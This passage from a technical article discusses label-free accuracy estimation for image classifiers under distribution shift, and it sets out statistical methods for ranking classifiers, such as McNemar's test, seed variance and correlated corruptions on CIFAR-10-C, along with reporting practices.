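| Agreement-on-the-line, adapted | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| ATC | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.0 | 7.4 |

On the corrupted sets, four of the five methods are within half a point of each other. The methods differ more on the more varied sets. Cartoons are especially hard. ATC's average error on them is 9.9 points, compared with 4.6 on the sets found by ordinary keyword searches. All methods' estimates also became less accurate when Sun, Leng and colleagues reduced the number of images per set.

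These figures still depend on labels. To turn each method's score on a set into an accuracy, the team used a line fitted to the scores and true accuracies of the other 179 sets. Someone with a new kind of image has no such labelled sets, and a line fitted to one kind of shift can fail on another. When Garg and colleagues fitted such a line for difference of confidences and applied it to new species, its estimates were still off by 13.3 points, while ATC without a fitted line was off by 10.2.

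### Estimating accuracy and ranking networks

An estimator's average error does not determine how well it ranks models. Suppose three networks have true accuracies of 86%, 87% and 88%. Estimates of 88%, 87% and 86% are off by only 1.3 points on average but reverse the order, while estimates of 96%, 97% and 98% preserve it despite being ten points too high. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports a result close to the second case for language models. Two label-free estimators overestimated every model, by 10 and 14 points on average, yet their ordering of the models had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true one.

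*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) distinguishes estimating one model's accuracy across many test sets from ranking many models. Published correlations often concern the first task. For example, ALine-D's rank correlation of 0.995 on CIFAR-10-C comes from a single ResNet-18 tested on every corruption and severity. It shows that the method can identify which distortions reduce that network's accuracy most, but not whether it can identify which of two networks is more accurate on foggy images.

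In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well ten estimators rank networks. They trained 19 network designs on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds each and compared each estimator's ranking with the true order. A Spearman rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the table, neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network gives the same answer to altered copies of an image.

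| Estimator | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.991 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.996 |
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.717 | 0.780 | 0.993 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.818 | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.845 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.884 | 0.423 | 0.364 | 0.958 |

Nine of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, but only four did on each of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. ATC's estimates on CIFAR-10.1 are typically within one to three percentage points of the true accuracy, but its ranking of the classifiers there is mediocre.

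Yu and colleagues suggest that these shifts are harder to handle because collecting new data is complex. But ImageNet-v2 is also a replication, and several estimators rank networks almost perfectly on it. A likelier reason is that the networks are too similar in accuracy. Three copies of one design with different random seeds have nearly the same accuracy, so their order on about 2,000 photographs is largely chance. Corruptions increase the differences in accuracy between networks, and the 109 published ImageNet models probably differ more to begin with.

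Methods for ranking classifiers on the new photographs should be compared with clean accuracy, which Yu and colleagues' main comparison leaves out. The simple version of agreement-on-the-line always gives the same ranking as clean accuracy, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every classifier's clean accuracy. ALine-D and ATC can change the order, but a correlation of 0.72 or 0.85 is evidence of useful extra information only if clean accuracy has a lower correlation on the same 57 networks.

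## When is a difference between two classifiers large enough to rank them?

On CIFAR-10.1 or the test images of CIFAR-10.2, a difference of less than about one percentage point between two good classifiers is usually small enough to be due to chance. CIFAR-10-C has far more images, but two networks trained the same way can differ on it by a percentage point, so a single run of each method may not be enough to rank them.

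### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

A classifier that scores 90% on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval from 88.6% to 91.3%. Readers often check whether two classifiers' intervals overlap, which is too strict when both are tested on the same images. Each interval allows for the chance that the test set contains unusually many hard images, but those images tend to lower both scores and leave the difference much the same.

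Only the images on which exactly one classifier is right affect the difference. Suppose only classifier A is right on $b$ of the $n$ images and only classifier B on $c$ of them. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$. On any single image, A's score minus B's is 1, −1 or 0, and it is nonzero on a share $u=(b+c)/n$ of the images. The variance of this number is $u$ minus the square of the lead, which is tiny for close competitors. The standard error of the lead is therefore about

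$$\sqrt{\frac{u}{n}}$$

If two classifiers are tested on the same 2,000 images and only one of them is right on 5% of those images, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about 1 point. If they had each scored 90% on separate sets of 2,000 images, the margin would be 1.9 points.

| Share of images on which exactly one is right | Margin with 2,000 images | Margin with 10,000 images |
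|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

McNemar's test turns the same idea into a decision. If the classifiers are equally good, each image that separates them is like a coin toss, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The test calculates

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and rejects equality at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. With 100 separating images, a split of 60 to 40 gives 4.0 and just passes, while 59 to 41 gives 3.2 and fails. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities is slightly stricter and requires 61 to 39, a lead of 1.1 points on 2,000 images.

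With two good networks, it is realistic to expect exactly one to be right on 5% of images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.4% accuracy on the original test set, and the published spread implies that exactly one of any two was right on about 4% of the images, or three-quarters of their error rate. Networks make more errors on CIFAR-10.1, so cases where only one of two is right are probably also more common there.

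### Rank changes on CIFAR-10.1

Recht and colleagues ranked 34 classifiers on the original test set and on version 4 of CIFAR-10.1. Thirteen have the same rank on both, 20 move by one to three places, and DARC, a ResNeXt with an extra training penalty, falls four.

The 34 classifiers form 561 pairs, of which 25 change order between the original CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10.1. In all 25, the two classifiers' accuracies are within 0.8 points of each other on the original test set and within 1.3 on CIFAR-10.1. The largest reversal is between ResNet-110 and a version of it with rearranged layers, which trails by 0.1 points on the original test set and leads by 1.3 on CIFAR-10.1. Even that lead is within the margin of error of 1.4 points if exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10.1 images.

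Spearman's rank correlation summarises such changes in one number. If $k$ classifiers move by $m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_k$ places, it is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum m_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if nobody moves and −1 if the order reverses completely. For all 34 classifiers the squared moves add up to 102, so $r_s$ is 0.98. The result is very different for the six neighbours in places 11 to 16 (places within the six are in brackets):

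| Network | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10.1, v4 | CIFAR-10.1, v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake, narrow version | 96.6% (1) | 89.8% (3) | 90.0% (5) |
| DARC | 96.6% (2) | 89.5% (6) | 89.9% (6) |
| ResNeXt, 4 branches | 96.4% (3) | 89.6% (5) | 90.1% (2) |
| PyramidNet | 96.3% (4) | 90.5% (1) | 90.5% (1) |
| ResNeXt, 8 branches | 96.2% (5) | 90.0% (2) | 90.1% (4) |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% (6) | 89.7% (4) | 90.1% (3) |

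Between clean accuracy and version 4, the squared rank differences add up to 46, so $r_s$ is 1 − 276/210, or −0.31. The six networks are within a point of each other on version 4, so their order there is largely due to chance, and version 6 puts them in a third order. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence that better networks do worse on new photographs. The correlation of 0.98 over the full list, like a high $R^2$, mostly reflects pairs that are far apart in accuracy.

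Comparing many classifiers also requires a wider margin. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find a difference in about two pairs on average. Dividing the 5% by 45 prevents this but raises the margin in the earlier example from 1.0 to 1.6 points.

### What Cutout added

Training the Shake-Shake network with Cutout raises its clean accuracy by 0.12 points, or 12 images out of 10,000, which is well within chance. On CIFAR-10.1, it raises accuracy by about 1.5 points, or about 30 images out of 2,021. This larger gain exceeds the margin unless exactly one of the two networks is right on more than about 12% of the images, which is unlikely given their errors of 7% and 9%. The network trained with Cutout is therefore probably better on new photographs, although the confidence intervals overlap.

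It is less clear whether Cutout helps more on new photographs than the linear trend predicts. Given the clean gain of 0.12 points, the trend predicts a gain of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, and the actual gain was 1.3 points larger than that. If the networks disagree at the rate Jordan's figures suggest, the margin of error on this excess is about 1.2 points, including the uncertainty in the clean gain. On version 6, the network scored 91.9% without Cutout and 93.1% with it, which reduces the excess to 1.0 points, within the margin. This pair also stands out because its two gains are so different, and a pair picked for that reason is more likely than most to be partly the result of luck.

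The networks may also differ in more than Cutout. The training settings that Recht and colleagues published in 2018 include a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve, for the Shake-Shake and Wide ResNet networks with Cutout but not for the ones without it. Part of either gain could come from the schedule.

### Lucky training runs

Training the same network with different random seeds gives different scores. In Jordan's experiment, the standard deviation between fully trained networks was 0.15 points on the original test set, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two best published methods have been less than one point apart.

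Almost none of this variation carries over to other images. Jordan split the test set into two halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points. To estimate how much the networks really differed, Jordan compared the measured variance with the variance expected if each network's errors on different images were independent flukes. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that mislabel image $i$, the estimate is

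$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{measured variance}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Independent random variation alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the measured 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 0.03 points in true accuracy.

Chance variation between training runs should be larger on CIFAR-10.1 because it has fewer images. At the disagreement rate implied by Jordan's figures, the accuracy of a network with an 8% error rate would vary by about 0.4 percentage points between runs. Recht and colleagues saw a difference of that size when they retrained a VGG network, which scored 84.9% instead of 85.3%. McNemar's test already accounts for this variation because it is part of the disagreement between the two classifiers.

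Runs of the same method differ more in true accuracy as the test images become less like the training images. For ImageNet networks, Jordan estimated a standard deviation between runs of 0.03 percentage points on the original images, 0.07 on ImageNet-v2 and 0.26 on a set of sketches. If CIFAR-10.1 resembles ImageNet-v2 in this respect, one run per method is usually enough there, but comparisons on a strongly shifted test set need several.

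### Why CIFAR-10-C does not have 750,000 independent images

The 15 main corruptions provide 750,000 test images, but these show only 10,000 photographs, each in 75 versions. A dog that is hard to recognise in fog is probably hard to recognise in snow as well. If $q$ is the average correlation between a classifier's results on two versions of one photograph, the test is worth about

$$\frac{750{,}000}{1+74q}$$

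independent images. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, that is about 32,000. For a classifier with 75% accuracy, the margin grows from 0.1 points to 0.5. McNemar's test on all 750,000 images would make the same mistake and find significant differences far too easily. A sounder method is to average the difference between two classifiers over the 75 versions of each photograph, and then calculate the standard error from the 10,000 averages.

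This still leaves out the variation between training runs, which Mintun and colleagues measured with ten Wide ResNets per method:

| Training | Average error on CIFAR-10-C | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 0.6 points |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 0.2 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 0.3 points |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 0.2 points |

If errors on the 750,000 images were independent, the standard deviation for standard training could be at most 0.05 points. It is larger, so each run's errors must be correlated across many images. On blue noise sample, one of Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, the standard networks' error varied by 5.1 points around an average of 42.9%. Even if each network's results on a photograph were perfectly correlated across all five severities, chance differences between the 10,000 photographs would explain only half a point of that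 variation, so some runs produce networks that classify images with this noise more accurately.

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can have similar clean accuracy but different accuracy on corrupted images, as *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tested a training method with eight random seeds. The networks' clean accuracies on ImageNet were between 68.2% and 68.5%, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight beat the baseline of 32.9%, so the method very likely helps, but the gain from the best seed was nearly twice the average, so reporting only that seed would have exaggerated the improvement.

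With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, two methods with one run each must differ by about 1.7 points before the gap exceeds the variation between runs. With ten runs each, about 0.6 points is enough. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of standard training, a Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9% and a ResNeXt 27.5%, a gap too small to rank them from single runs. AugMix's lead of almost 16 points over standard training is far larger than either threshold.

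*Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning* (Bui and Maifeld-Carucci, 2022) averaged ten runs of a Wide ResNet for each of several training methods. Adding a rotation task raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 66.2% to 64.4%. If these runs varied about as much as Mintun and colleagues' did, the reversal is far too large to be chance. It may not hold for better-trained networks, though, because a well-trained Wide ResNet reaches about 96% on clean images.

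Mintun and colleagues compare the 15 corruptions to a test set with 15 items, and a few items can decide a ranking. More runs or photographs do not add corruptions. On the ImageNet version of their ten new corruptions, AutoAugment had 55.7% error against 57.7% for standard training. Without two of the ten, blue noise sample and checkerboard, its lead fell from 2 points to 0.1. Recalculating the ranking with each corruption left out in turn would reveal this kind of dependence.

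### Unfair comparisons

A researcher who trains ten networks and reports the one that does best on CIFAR-10.1 gains about 0.6 points on average, if runs vary by 0.4 points and are otherwise equal. Reporting the best of many checkpoints from one training run has a similar but smaller effect, because successive checkpoints give similar answers. A network selected on CIFAR-10-C may really be better at those corruptions, but the researcher has then used the test to tune the model. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci avoided both problems by choosing each model on held-out training images.

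Extra training images can include test images. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues built a widely used set of 500,000 extra images from Tiny Images, using a classifier to find pictures that resembled the CIFAR-10 classes. They removed close matches to the CIFAR-10 test set, but that filter does not catch images from CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2, which need a separate search. Overlap is more likely than if the images had been picked at random from Tiny Images, because the builders of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 also looked for clear examples of the ten classes.

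If 10% of the test images leak into the training data and the network would otherwise mislabel 10% of those, memorising them raises accuracy by at most one percentage point. The gain is smaller if a program labelled the extra training images, because the network may then memorise a wrong label. Leaked photographs from the original test set also affect CIFAR-10-C, which contains 75 corrupted versions of each one. Searching web pretraining data for leaked test images requires shrinking the web pictures to 32 by 32 pixels before comparing them.

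Other comparisons fail because the scores measure different things. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci average their results over versions 4 and 6 of CIFAR-10.1, so their figures can't be compared directly with results on either version. The plain Shake-Shake network scores 91.4% on one version and 91.9% on the other, a gap as large as many claimed improvements. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) averages CIFAR-10-C results over 17 corruptions instead of the usual 15. Some papers divide a classifier's errors by a baseline's, which puts their scores on a different scale.

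### What a paper should report

Readers need to know exactly which images the classifiers were tested on, so a paper should state the version of CIFAR-10.1 and, for CIFAR-10-C, the corruptions, the severities and the formula for the average. It should also state whether it used the published files or generated the corruptions anew, since Mintun and colleagues warn that this can change results on fine-grained corruptions. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) is a good example. It fixed its procedure for CIFAR-10.1 before running the network, named version 4, and published checksums so others can confirm they have identical files.

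The paper should also describe any extra training data, the search for test images in that data, and the images used to choose settings and checkpoints. It should give the number of runs and the result of each. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states that all its reported training runs, including those for CIFAR-10-C, used seed 1024. Using one fixed seed makes the runs easier to repeat, but doesn't show how much another seed would change the ranking.

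Three runs per classifier are better than one but often too few to rank two classifiers. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two variants of a method on ImageNet-R with three seeds each and found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.8. The paper rightly does not call the variants equivalent, because the interval includes differences of more than half a point in either direction.

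The most useful addition is a file with each classifier's predicted class for every test image. With it, a reader can run McNemar's test, which needs $b$ and $c$ and so can't be run from an accuracy table alone. The reader can also recalculate an average over 15 corruptions instead of 17, or rescore the classifiers after someone corrects a wrong label. Four bits are enough to record one of ten classes, so the predictions for all 750,000 main images in CIFAR-10-C take up less than 400 kilobytes per classifier.
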